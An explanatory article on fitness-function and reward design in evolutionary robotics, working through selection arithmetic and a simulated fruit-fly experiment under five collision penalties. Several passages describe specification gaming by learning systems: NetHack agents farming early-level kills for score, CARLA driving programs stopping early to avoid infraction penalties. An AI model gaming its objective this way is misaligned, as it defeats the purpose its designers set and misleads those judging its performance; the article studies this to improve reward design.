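# Digital organisms and reward design: what evolved behaviour shows about fitness functions

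## Digital organisms, fitness functions and rewards

A digital organism is a computer program or simulated body with a genome, a string of numbers or instructions that it passes to its offspring with occasional random changes. The organism's behaviour determines how many copies of its genome enter the next generation. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media, breed such organisms to learn how evolution works. Engineers breed them to obtain something useful, such as a program that steers a robot.

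*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differences in fitness. A computer can meet all three. Copying a genome in memory is replication, changing a few of its entries at random is variation, and any rule that gives some organisms more offspring than others creates differences in fitness. In engineering work, that rule is usually based on a fitness function, a formula the experimenter writes to score an organism's behaviour over its lifetime.

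### One generation

An experimenter begins a run by filling a population of genomes with random numbers. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2016), in *Flies as Ship Captains?*, started their simulated fruit flies from 100 genomes of 5,000 random integers each. But they also planted in each genome four markers that signal the start of a gene, because this speeds up the early generations.

Software then builds a controller, the part of the organism that turns sensor readings into actions, from each genome. In robot work the controller is usually a small artificial neural network, made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016) explains that the genome can then be a list of those strengths. Other encodings also work. In the fruit-fly genomes, a gene describes a logic gate by specifying which sensors or internal units the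 gate reads, where it writes its result, and how probable each result is.

The simulation then runs each controller for one lifetime. At every time step it supplies sensor readings, the controller returns an action, and the simulation works out the consequences. The simulated flies lived for 25,000 steps and could only walk ahead or stop at each one. Nobody corrects an organism while it lives. Most controllers built from random genomes do nothing sensible, but some do slightly less badly than others, and those differences are enough for selection to begin.

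When the lifetime ends, the program uses the fitness function to turn what happened into a single score. If the organism is meant to move around without hitting things, the function might add a little for each step of movement (a reward term) and subtract something for each collision (a penalty term). The program uses the scores to choose parents, then copies their genomes with errors, or mutations, which may change a single number, delete a gene or duplicate one. Many algorithms also combine parts of two parents' genomes (crossover), but Tehrani-Saleh and Adami left this out. The offspring replace their parents and the cycle repeats. The flies evolved this way for 50,000 generations.

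Chance affects almost every step, so two runs with identical settings can end in different behaviour. Experimenters therefore repeat each run from different random starts and call each repetition a replicate. The review article *Evolutionary robotics* notes that a result that turns up once proves only that it is possible.

### Roulette wheels and tournaments

A score has no effect until a selection rule uses it to set how many offspring an organism has. Suppose four organisms, A, B, C and D, end their lives with scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the program has four places to fill in the next generation.

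Roulette-wheel selection gives each organism a slice of an imaginary wheel in proportion to its score. The scores add up to 20, so A gets 8/20 of the wheel, or 40%. The program spins the wheel once for each of the four places, so A has 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 offspring on average and D has 0.4. D will sometimes have more than its average by chance.

In tournament selection, the program draws a small group at random and lets the best member reproduce. Suppose each group is two draws, and the same organism can be drawn twice. A wins every tournament it enters. The probability that both draws miss A is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so A wins a given tournament with probability 7/16, about 44%. D reproduces only when it is drawn twice, which has probability 1/16.

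The table gives each organism's chance of filling a given place. One column shows the chances under roulette-wheel selection if the experimenter adds 100 points to every organism's score.

| Organism | Score | Roulette wheel | Roulette wheel, everyone 100 points higher | Tournament of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 40% | 25.7% | 43.75% |
| B | 6 | 30% | 25.2% | 31.25% |
| C | 4 | 20% | 24.8% | 18.75% |
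| D | 2 | 10% | 24.3% | 6.25% |

The extra points nearly eliminate selection on the wheel but don't affect the tournament, which uses only the order of the scores. Changing the scores can also strengthen selection on the wheel. If A scores 80 instead of 8, its slice grows to 87%, while its chance in the tournament stays at 44%. The same fitness function can therefore produce strong selection or almost none, depending on the selection rule. Penalties can push an organism's score below zero, for example after many collisions. Because the wheel can't have negative slices, the experimenter must shift such scores upwards or cut them off at zero before spinning.

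Small advantages compound over generations. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated the expected effect of repeated selection without mutation. On the roulette wheel, each type's share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by its score raised to the power of the number of generations. After three generations, a large population that began with equal numbers of A, B, C and D is therefore in the ratio 8³ : 6³ : 4³ : 2³, or 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. Under tournaments of two, the share of everything other than A falls from 3/4 to (3/4)⁸ in the same time, leaving A with 90%. Larger tournaments increase A's share even faster.

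However, a population that quickly fills up with copies of an early leader may settle on a mediocre design before a better one can appear. Goldberg and Deb call this premature convergence.

### Selection with and without a written score

Roulette wheels and tournaments are both methods of explicit selection, in which somebody has written down what counts as success. Lehman and colleagues compare it to horse breeding, where a breeder who wants faster horses measures their speed and mates the fastest. A fitness function automates the breeder's decision about which animals reproduce.

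In nature, some animals survive long enough to reproduce and others do not. "Fitness" is a name for that outcome, not a score assigned by a breeder. Experimenters can reproduce this process in a computer by making organisms compete for processor time or for memory in which to write their genomes. The organisms that copy themselves persist. This is called implicit selection, and researchers use it mostly to study evolution, since they cannot use it to directly specify a particular result.

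The "weasel" program, which the biologist Richard Dawkins described in 1986, is an extreme case of explicit selection. Random strings of letters evolve towards a fixed line of Shakespeare, and the program scores each string by its distance from that line. Dawkins's example shows how much faster cumulative selection is than blind guessing, but *How Information Evolves* (2026) points out that the scoring rule contained the answer from the start. Most fitness functions specify how to measure a good performance but leave open what one looks like.

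Some systems fall in between. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated world with about half a million random programs, each 32 bytes long, and gave none of them the ability to reproduce. The computer joins two programs end to end and runs the combined code. A program reproduces if that code happens to copy it over the other. Programs that correctly evaluate a given polynomial get more of these encounters. Solving the problem does not make copies, though, and a program that can copy itself sooner or later overwrites one that can only solve the problem.

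In their populations, the earliest successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, leaving no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. It recovered only when a more compact copying method took over and freed some of those bytes. Avida, an older and much-used platform, ties problem-solving more closely to copying. Solving a task earns an organism extra processor time, which speeds up a copying instruction that the designers built in.

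In the robotics literature, "explicit" and "implicit" also have another meaning. Silva and colleagues call a fitness function explicit when it has many components that constrain how the robot may solve its task, and implicit when it has few. Both kinds are explicit selection by the definitions above.

### Reward during life

Reinforcement learning also starts from a number that a person has defined, but applies it to a single agent that improves with experience. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines it as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward signal. At each time step the agent observes its situation and acts, and the environment returns a reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward over the long run. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it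 has to try actions and see what rewards follow. The reward for a good action may come only much later.

The relevant difference between learning and evolution here is timing. A learner receives reward during its life and changes in response. An organism under a fitness function keeps the controller it was born with, and selection acts afterwards on its total score. Suppose a robot turns left and hits a wall. A learning robot gets a negative reward at that moment, and its algorithm can make a left turn in that spot less likely next time. An evolved robot's controller stays the same. The collision lowers the robot's final score, which reduces its expected number of offspring. Genomes that produce left turns in front of walls therefore leave fewer copies, and such turns become rarer over the generations.

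The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* describes this as a wasteful use of experience, because the algorithm judges the whole policy at once and cannot identify the bad move. Mistakes made on the way to a good total get as much credit as the moves that earned it. However, the chapter notes that evolutionary methods sometimes find creative solutions that other methods miss. Selection and training also differ in deeper ways, which affect how far a result about one applies to the other.

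### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A fitness score or reward rarely measures exactly what its designer wants. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to walk stably may score the distance it walks before falling. Distance is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim.

Proxies are often unavoidable. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel on learning systems to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Learning agents succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's running score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the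 early levels and killed monsters there, which raised their scores without bringing them closer to the amulet.

Dharna and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship, people usually cite the general form that Marilyn Strathern gave it in a 1997 article on audits of British universities.

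Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally, because many proxies keep working while people optimise them. Recent mathematical work tries to identify when they do. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal G as the sum of the proxy M and the discrepancy ξ between them (G = M + ξ), and examines what happens to G in cases where M is very high. Sometimes G keeps rising towards its maximum, and the law does not apply. In what the paper calls the strong case, G falls towards its minimum as M rises.

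*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) traces the outcome of optimising a proxy to how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Optimisation remains useful if the goal produces extreme values more readily than the discrepancy does. As extreme discrepancies become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. An extremely high score may therefore reflect real merit or a rare, large mismatch between the score and the aim. Selection over thousands of generations favours extremely high scores, so an experimenter who breeds digital organisms has good reason to check which explanation holds.

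An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the objective as written but fails its purpose. Researchers who study learning systems call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the score, as in NetHack, from flaws in the world, where the scoring is reasonable but a bug or missing constraint makes it possible to bypass the task. They acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, because the score and the world together define the task. Usually, though, a flaw in the score requires a new formula, while a flaw in the world requires correcting the simulation.

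Emergent behaviour is a wider category, covering anything that nobody wrote into the organism or named in the fitness function and that arose from selection in the environment. Many exploits are emergent, but so are results that please the experimenter. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, report that their robot came to return periodically to a battery charger, guided by a kind of map that they had not designed but that had formed in its neural network. Such results can surprise even the person who wrote the whole program. Lehman and colleagues relate this to a well-known theorem of computer science, which states that the outcome of many programs cannot be known without running them.

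### Why movement and collisions

Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, list obstacle avoidance, wall-following, light-seeking and arena cleaning among the behaviours that researchers had by then evolved on real robots. Obstacle avoidance and wall-following appeal partly because a machine can score them by counting steps and bumps. Silva and colleagues recount that in a 1992 project that evolved walking in a six-legged robot, a person had to watch and score every trial. Automatic scoring is a large practical advantage because an evolutionary run needs thousands of trials or more.

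The task is also harder than it sounds, because its two goals, moving and avoiding collisions, conflict. An organism can avoid running into anything by never moving, or collect the full reward for movement by never stopping and accepting the collisions, and neither strategy requires sensing. To do well at both goals, a controller has to use its sensors and give up some movement at the right moments. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami based their fly experiment on this trade-off, with movement representing everything an animal has to walk to do, such as finding food and mates. Whether an organism benefits from using its sensors depends on the size of the collision penalty relative to the reward for walking, and the experimenter chooses both.

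## The arithmetic of rewarding movement and penalising collisions

An experimenter who penalises collisions has to decide how much walking one collision should cancel. In the fly experiment, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami split each life into 100 encounters, each with one moving object. An encounter lasted 250 time steps, and each step spent walking earned 0.004 points, so a fly that walked throughout earned the maximum of 1 point. The penalty ratio, P, is the penalty for one collision divided by that maximum. At P = 1 a collision cancels one full encounter of walking, and at P = 10 it cancels ten.

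The score for a lifetime is a sum over encounters:

fitness = Σ (m − P × c)

Here m is the share of the encounter that the organism spent moving, and c is 1 if it collided and 0 if it did not. Before running a simulation, we can use simple arithmetic to work out which strategies this formula favours.

### Three strategies under the additive score

Suppose half of all encounters are dangerous, meaning that an organism will collide if it keeps walking. A careful organism recognises each dangerous encounter, stops for 30% of it while the object passes, and walks for the rest. It walks throughout safe encounters. An organism at rest receives no penalty. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

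An organism that always moves earns 1 point per encounter and loses P points in half of its encounters, so it averages 1 − P/2. One that never moves averages 0. The careful organism earns 1 in a safe encounter and 0.7 in a dangerous one, an average of 0.85.

| Penalty ratio P | Always moving | Never moving | Stopping only when needed | Dangers an organism must recognise to beat never moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
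| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | just above 0% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.85 | 37% |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.85 | 64% |
| 10 | −4 | 0 | 0.85 | 82% |

The careful strategy scores best in every row, and its score does not depend on P because it never collides. The formula seems safe at any of these penalties if it is judged only by its top-scoring behaviour.

No organism starts out careful, however. Suppose one recognises a share d of the dangerous encounters and walks straight through the others. It loses 0.3 points in each danger it recognises and P points in each one it misses. Since half of all encounters are dangerous, its average score is

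1 − 0.15d − 0.5(1 − d)P

It beats an organism that never moves when this is greater than 0, which for P of 1 or more means

d > (0.5P − 1) / (0.5P − 0.15)

The last column of the table comes from this condition. At P = 2, an organism that recognises even a few dangers outscores one that does nothing. At P = 10, an organism that avoids four out of five dangers still scores −0.12 per encounter, which is lower than the score for doing nothing.

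The selection rule can make this worse. If the program sets negative scores to zero before roulette-wheel selection, then at P = 10 an organism that recognises 10% of dangers gets the same score as one that recognises 80%, so selection cannot favour the better one. Adding the same amount to every score preserves the difference between them, but organisms at rest are still more likely to be selected than either.

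Low penalties cause a milder problem. At P = 1, an organism that ignores every danger averages 0.5, and one that recognises a tenth of them averages 0.535. On a wheel that uses the raw scores, the better organism's slice is only 7% larger. At P = 2, the same improvement raises the average from 0 to 0.085, so the better organism has a slice while the other, on average, has none. Below P = 0.3, stopping lowers the score more than the collision it prevents would, so always moving becomes the best strategy.

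### Relaxing the assumptions

The assumption about needless stops affects how much an organism gains by telling dangerous objects from safe ones. An organism that made the same well-timed stop in every encounter would average 0.70 points, so discriminating adds only 0.15 points per encounter, whatever the value of P. Stopping for dangers instead of ignoring them is worth 0.35 points at P = 1 and 4.85 at P = 10. A heavier penalty therefore increases the pressure to stop but not the pressure to discriminate, although an experimenter studying perception is probably more interested in discrimination.

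The other assumption, that organisms at rest are never penalised, favours staying still. Moving objects could hit a stationary organism, and the program could penalise that too. If this happened in one encounter in ten, an organism that never moved would average −1 instead of 0 at P = 10. If nothing else changed, a walker would then need to recognise 62% of dangers to beat it, down from 82%. Whether the program penalises collisions the organism did not cause can therefore matter about as much as the size of the penalty.

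### When the warning is unreliable

So far we have assumed that every recognised danger is real. The simulated flies had to rely on a visual cue, an object's image moving from back to front across the eye. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated how often this cue would precede a collision if objects appeared at random positions and moved in random directions. They assumed that a fly can see up to 60 mm away and counts as hit when an object comes within 15 mm. Only about 20 to 30% of encounters with the cue would end in a collision.

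Let p be the share of warned encounters that would end in a collision if the organism walked on. Walking on then costs pP on average, and stopping costs the movement forgone. Stopping pays when

pP > movement forgone

With a stop of 30%, a fully reliable warning is worth obeying at any P above 0.3. If p is 0.2, P has to exceed 1.5. At P = 1, an organism therefore scores higher on average by ignoring such a warning, even though it will sometimes collide.

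Tehrani-Saleh and Adami avoided unreliable warnings by arranging the encounters so that every object that gave the warning would hit a fly that kept walking. They argue that this did not significantly affect the outcome. The program scores a fly only at the end of its life, so an unreliable warning should act like a lower penalty. The average scores support this, because they depend only on the product of the penalty, P, and the probability that the warning is right, p. For example, a warning that is right one time in five with P = 10 gives the same averages as a perfect one with P = 2.

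They add that an unreliable cue is also a noisier one. Take an organism that ignores 50 warnings in its lifetime. With perfect warnings and P = 2, it has 50 collisions and loses 100 points. With warnings that are right one time in five and P = 10, it has 10 collisions and loses 100 points on average, but the loss has a standard deviation of about 28 points if each organism meets its own random objects. A mutation that makes it heed a tenth of the warnings adds only 8.5 points on average. Selection acts on the scores of single lifetimes, so it would often miss such an improvement. A less reliable warning is therefore equivalent to a lower penalty in its effect on average scores, but not in how easily the behaviour evolves.

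### Multiplying instead of adding

The other standard form multiplies its terms. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, used it for a small round robot with two wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors, which had to drive around a narrow looping corridor:

fitness = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, so it is 0 when the robot drives straight and 1 when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions. The variable i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three variables run from 0 to 1, and the robot can measure them itself. The factors in the formula reward speed, straight travel and distance from obstacles. The program evaluates the formula every 300 milliseconds, for 80 cycles per robot.

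The table works through some cases and compares the product with a plain average of the same factors.

| Behaviour | V | 1 − √Δv | 1 − i | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in the open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Spinning at full speed in the open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Driving straight at full speed beside a wall (i = 0.9) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Moderate speed, slight turn, some distance from the wall | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

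If the score is the average of the factors, a robot can neglect one factor completely and still do about as well as the sensible robot in the bottom row. Multiplying the factors prevents this, because a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero.

A robot can still trade some distance from walls for speed, but its score stays the same only if V rises by the same factor by which 1 − i falls. Raising V from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the score by 1.5, which exactly offsets a fall in 1 − i from 0.75 to 0.5. A fast robot can therefore drive somewhat closer to walls than a slow one and get the same score.

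The square root in the formula makes even gentle curves lower the score noticeably. A difference of just 0.01 between the wheel speeds reduces it by 10%, and a difference of 0.04 reduces it by 20%. The proximity term measures closeness rather than contact, so a robot in a narrow passage loses points without touching anything. Floreano and Mondada point out that no factor could reach its maximum in their corridor without lowering another. In a later overview, *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, they add that only a robot driving straight at full speed in open space could score 1.0, and that the highest score any robot reached in the corridor was 0.3. The formula also has two equal maxima, one for each direction of travel, so it does not specify which end of the robot should be the front.

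The two forms also treat a single mistake differently. The product never falls below zero, so one cycle spent against a wall lowers a robot's score by at most 1/80 of what it could have earned. The robot loses much more only if it gets stuck there. Under the additive score with P = 10, one collision cancels the reward for walking in ten encounters. Standing still protects against that loss, but under the product it earns the lowest possible score.

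### A product that rewards stopping early

This advantage depends on when the multiplication happens. The public benchmark for CARLA, a driving simulator, scores self-driving programs by the share of a route they complete. Version 2.0 multiplied that share by a penalty factor for every infraction. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), infractions were so frequent that programs often benefited from stopping early.

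Suppose a car has four evenly spaced collisions on a full route, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. If it stops halfway, after two collisions, it scores 50 × 0.6² = 18. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 13. Finishing doubles the distance, but the two extra penalties also reduce the credit for the first half. In the corridor robot's formula, a bad cycle could not reduce the points from earlier cycles.

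Version 2.1 of the benchmark divides the completed share by 1 plus a weighted count of infractions. With a weight of 2/3, the first collision still multiplies the score by 0.6, but stopping halfway now gives 21 and finishing gives 27. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the score is R/(1 + kR), where R is the completed share and k depends on how often the car commits infractions. Driving further then always raises the score, because this expression grows with R for any positive k.

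### The best score and the reachable one

According to *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics* (Doncieux, 2014), a fitness function both defines the goal and guides the search. A formula can define the goal well but guide the search badly. Selection only compares organisms that already exist, so a behaviour can have the highest possible score and still never evolve. The review *Evolutionary robotics* states that the fitness measure has to increase, on average, from the first random controllers towards the wanted behaviour.

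The additive score fails this requirement when P is high. If a mutation makes one organism in a motionless population walk through one encounter in ten without using its sensors, that organism's average score changes by 0.1 × (1 − P/2). This is a gain of 0.05 at P = 1, no change at P = 2, and a loss of 0.4 at P = 10. When P is above 2, standing still is therefore a local optimum with respect to blind walking, because small changes away from it lower the score even though a much better behaviour exists that takes larger changes to reach.

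An organism could also rest by default and walk only when a cue suggests that the encounter is safe. If the cue is right with probability a, walking through the encounter earns 1 point and loses (1 − a)P on average, so it raises the score when a is greater than 1 − 1/P. This threshold is 67% at P = 3, 80% at P = 5 and 90% at P = 10. A lineage that found such a cue could advance from rest in small steps, for instance by evolving to recognise more safe encounters. But when the penalty is heavy, the cue must be very accurate from the beginning, and random mutations rarely produce such a cue.

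The multiplicative score rises more gently near rest. A robot with a top speed of 80 mm per second scores 0.025 when it creeps straight ahead in the open at 2 mm per second, and a mutation that doubles its speed doubles its score. Floreano and Mondada report that the best robots of the early generations crept along at about this speed, while most of the others rotated in place.

A fitness function that multiplies its terms can also leave a search without guidance. A controller that would avoid walls perfectly but never turns its wheels scores zero, even though it has solved half of the problem. If every controller in the first generation scores zero, selection has no basis for preferring one over another. *Overcoming the bootstrap problem in evolutionary robotics using behavioral diversity* describes this as one of the main challenges of the field and proposes exploring varied behaviours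 until one scores above the minimum.

Some changes to a fitness function change the goal, and others only help the search. *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selection pressures in evolutionary robotics, calls the first kind goal refiners and the second process helpers. The straightness factor is a goal refiner, because without it spinning at full speed in the open would score a perfect 1. Lowering the penalty ratio P can have either effect, depending on how far it is lowered. Between P = 1 and P = 10 the careful strategy remains the best of those considered here, so lowering P within that range keeps the goal the same and makes it easier to reach. Lowering P below 0.3 would change the goal. An experimenter could start a run with a low penalty within the safe range and raise it once the organisms had begun to use their sensors. Adding a separate objective, such as diversity of behaviour,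 can also help the search.

Designers of rewards for learning systems face the same choice. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars with a reward that multiplies progress along the route by penalty factors. A collision ends the run and subtracts a fixed amount. They warn that this amount must be small, because cars crash often early in training and a large penalty would punish them for starting to drive. They also tried an older reward that added up separate terms for speed, position and orientation, so a parked car could still score well on the last two. With that reward and larger batches of training data, their learner got stuck not driving on many routes.

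## A controlled experiment with simulated fruit flies under five collision penalties

When two fruit flies walk towards the same spot, often only one of them stops. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami wanted to know whether the need to avoid collisions alone could have produced this habit. They bred simulated flies under the additive score at five penalty ratios and kept everything else the same, so the study also directly tests how changing one number in a fitness function affects evolved behaviour.

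### Which fly stops

Zabala, Polidoro and colleagues (2012), in *A Simple Strategy for Detecting Moving Objects during Locomotion*, examined recordings of flies in a flat arena. When two flies were on course to collide, the one due to reach the crossing point second stopped and the other walked on. The fly that stopped saw the other's image move from the back of its eye towards the front, while the fly that kept going saw the image move from front to back.

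To check that the direction in which an image moved mattered, the researchers used magnets to drive a fly-sized robot near real female flies. They recorded 10,047 encounters with 46 flies. When the robot's image moved quickly from back to front, the flies stopped with a probability of about 0.6, compared with about 0.15 when it moved from front to back. Direction made no difference when the motors ran without the robot.

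Zabala and colleagues favoured an explanation based on the limits of vision. As a fly walks straight ahead, everything stationary around it appears to drift from front to back, which makes a moving object drifting in that direction hard to pick out. Only a moving object can appear to drift from back to front. They also considered a right-of-way rule like the one boat captains use, but found it "not easy to imagine a selective scenario" that would produce one.

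In *Generalized Regressive Motion*, Chalupka, Dickinson and Perona (2015) proved that stopping for back-to-front motion can prevent collisions. They considered two points moving at constant speeds along straight paths that cross. The point that will arrive second sees the other move from back to front until the other reaches the crossing, while the point that will arrive first sees motion from front to back. If both stop when they see back-to-front motion, exactly one of them gives way. The proof does not show that natural selection would favour this rule strongly enough for it to evolve.

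### The simulated fly

Each simulated fly has an eye of 12 pixels spread over 280 degrees. A pixel is 1 if an object within range falls in its part of the view, and 0 otherwise. A single output makes the fly walk when it is 1 and stop when it is 0. Three internal nodes can carry information from one time step to the next.

The controller is a Markov brain, a network of logic gates. Each gate has its own table listing a result for every combination of inputs, whereas the units in a conventional neural network typically all perform the same kind of calculation (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017, *Markov Brains*). At every time step, all the gates read their inputs and write their results in parallel. The tables can contain probabilities, but Tehrani-Saleh and Adami allowed only zeros and ones, so the same inputs and memory always led to the same action.

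One reading of the eye shows where an object is but not which way it is moving, so a fly needs memory to tell the two directions apart. Two gates are enough for one pair of neighbouring pixels. Suppose pixel A faces further back than pixel B. One gate copies A into an internal node, which holds the value for the next step. The other gate reads that node and B, and outputs 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The fly then stops when an object moves from A to B in one step, but not when it moves from B to A. The stop lasts only one step, so a fly that has to wait for an object to pass needs more gates or must use its memory better.

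Nodes return to 0 after every step unless a gate writes a 1 to them again, so a fly with no gate connected to its output never moves. Even to walk blindly, a fly needs a gate that keeps switching its output on.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used penalty ratios of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, with 20 replicates at each.

### Counting correct responses

A fly's RCC value measures how closely it followed the rule. It is the number of encounters, out of 100, in which the fly responded correctly, either by stopping at some point while an object moved from back to front or by never stopping while an object moved from front to back. RCC stands for "regressive-collision-cue", and "regressive" is the technical term for back-to-front motion.

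A fly scores 50 if it never stops, never moves, or stops briefly for every object it sees, because half of the encounters involve each direction. The value measures only whether stopping depends on direction, so it cannot by itself distinguish a population that never stops from one that never moves. It also counts every stop, however short, even if the stop does not prevent a collision.

### What evolved

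The rule evolved only at penalty ratios of 2 and 3, and not in every replicate. Running the experiment for longer made no significant difference.

The most successful fly in one replicate at ratio 2 had an RCC value of 97. It failed to stop for one object moving from back to front and stopped needlessly for two moving the other way. When it stopped, it paused for only part of the encounter and then walked on, with shorter pauses for objects whose images crossed the eye very fast. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami found that evolved flies distinguished the two directions only in the parts of the eye where collisions were most frequent. They also traced this fly's ancestors back to the random genome at the start of the run. Along that line, the score peaked when the RCC value was high and fell when the RCC value dropped.

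Across all 20 replicates at ratio 2, the mean score and the mean RCC value were each about 20% lower than the best fly's. That puts the mean RCC value near 78, or 22 wrong responses per lifetime. If we assume, as before, that a stop takes up 30% of an encounter, a missed danger scores 1.7 points less than a correct response, and a needless stop scores 0.3 points less. The mean score would be over 40% below the best fly's if all 22 errors were missed dangers, but only about 5% below if all were needless stops. A drop of 20% corresponds to roughly nine missed dangers and 13 needless stops. This rough estimate suggests that many of the less successful flies avoided collisions by stopping too often, which fits Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's remark that the flies evolved various ways of avoiding collisions.

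At ratio 1, the flies mostly ignored collisions. Their RCC value was about 55, which Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute to the flies stopping in the most obvious cases. If these flies made no needless stops, they stopped for about five of the 50 dangerous objects. At the higher ratios, flies stayed in place.

The table sets these results beside the recognition thresholds from the earlier arithmetic.

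| Penalty ratio | Dangers a fly must recognise to beat never moving | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Near-indifference to collisions |
| 2 | just above 0% | The rule, in some replicates |
| 3 | 37% | The rule, in some replicates |
| 5 | 64% | Standing still |
| 10 | 82% | Standing still |

The experiment tested only five collision penalties, so it gives only rough limits for the useful range. The lower limit is between 1 and 2, and the upper limit is between 3 and 5.

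### Earlier attempts with the same score

Other settings mattered besides the penalty. *The Evolution of Fundamental Neural Circuits for Cognition in Silico* (Tehrani-Saleh, 2021), a dissertation that reprints the experiment, describes several earlier versions in which the rule did not evolve. In the first, flies shared an arena, earned points for walking and lost points for colliding with each other. When the flies could turn, each evolved to walk in circles in its own small space. This earned the full reward for movement and avoided the other flies without having to judge their direction.

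In another version, two flies that could not turn shared an arena. They evolved to stop as soon as they sensed each other, whichever way the other was moving. Tehrani-Saleh then adopted a design modelled on the robot experiment, with a single object crossing the view of a fly that could only walk ahead or stop.

The final design therefore prevented circling by removing the ability to turn, and kept the formula the same. The range of 2 to 3 is specific to this world, because a fly that can turn can earn the reward at any penalty by circling, without learning to recognise danger.

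### Why the best strategy did not always evolve

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami describe constant walking as the optimal strategy at low penalties, but add that it is probably only a local optimum. The earlier arithmetic supports calling it a local optimum, because the careful strategy scores best at all five ratios. We therefore need another reason why the careful strategy evolved at only two of them.

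One possible explanation is that it is harder to reach, because the thresholds in the table rise steeply with the penalty. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami similarly write that heavy penalties discourage walking and so keep the flies from exploring other strategies.

An easier intermediate strategy is to pause for every object, which requires no sense of direction and averages 0.7 points if every pause is well timed. Imperfect timing loses many more points when the penalty is high. If a share m of dangerous encounters ends in a collision, the average is 0.7 − 0.5mP, where P is the penalty ratio. The fly does better than standing still if it collides in less than 70% of dangerous encounters at ratio 2, 47% at ratio 3, 28% at ratio 5, and 14% at ratio 10. A crude version of this strategy can therefore survive and improve at the two ratios where the rule evolved, but has little chance at ratio 10.

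The controller's structure may also have made it harder for the flies to evolve stopping. Hintze and colleagues explain that in older Markov brains with binary nodes, a node that received several results became 1 if any of them was 1. If the simulated flies worked this way, adding a gate could not stop a fly when another gate already switched its walking output on at every step. A mutation would have to alter or remove that other gate. This could help explain why flies at ratio 1 remained nearly indifferent to collisions even though they had much to gain by stopping.

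A follow-up by the same group gives some idea of how complicated a sense of direction is. Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018), in *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, studied Markov brains that evolved only to detect motion. The dissertation's chapter on this work reports that they removed gates one at a time from 75 evolved brains and found that between two and ten were essential, with an average of 4.8. A hand-written detector became more complex when they let it evolve further, so the average is higher than the minimum needed. Still, several gates have to work together before a fly benefits at all from sensing direction.

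Small design choices also affected how easily such detectors evolved. Tehrani-Saleh first tried two common ways of reading the brain's answer, and both made the task hard to evolve, partly because ten of the 16 possible input patterns represented a stationary object. Tehrani-Saleh solved this by accepting two output patterns as "stationary" and adjusting the reward for each pattern according to how common its class was. In the collision experiment, by contrast, the score did not directly reward recognising direction, and that ability added little for a fly that already paused for everything.

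Populations at ratios 5 and 10 may have failed because the strategy was hard to reach, but neither the motion-detection study nor the dissertation tested this. One test would be to place the successful fly from ratio 2 in a population at ratio 10. If its descendants took over and kept the rule, the heavy penalty must have prevented the strategy from evolving rather than made the strategy itself unsuccessful. Another test would be to start populations at ratio 2 and raise the penalty gradually.

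Chalupka and colleagues varied the flies' behaviour directly, whereas the evolution experiment varied the score. They simulated groups of ten flies that stopped when back-to-front motion exceeded a set speed, and tried many combinations of that threshold and the width of the region in which the flies looked for the motion. These combinations produced a wide range of compromises between avoiding collisions and avoiding needless stops. In the evolution experiment, raising the penalty took the flies from near-indifference to standing still, with only a narrow range of useful caution in between, rather than moving them smoothly towards greater caution.

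### Scores below zero

The selection rule is another possible explanation. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used roulette-wheel selection, which cannot handle negative scores, but their formula can produce them. A fly that always walks ends its life with −50 points at ratio 3 and −400 at ratio 10. They do not specify how the program converted such scores into selection probabilities.

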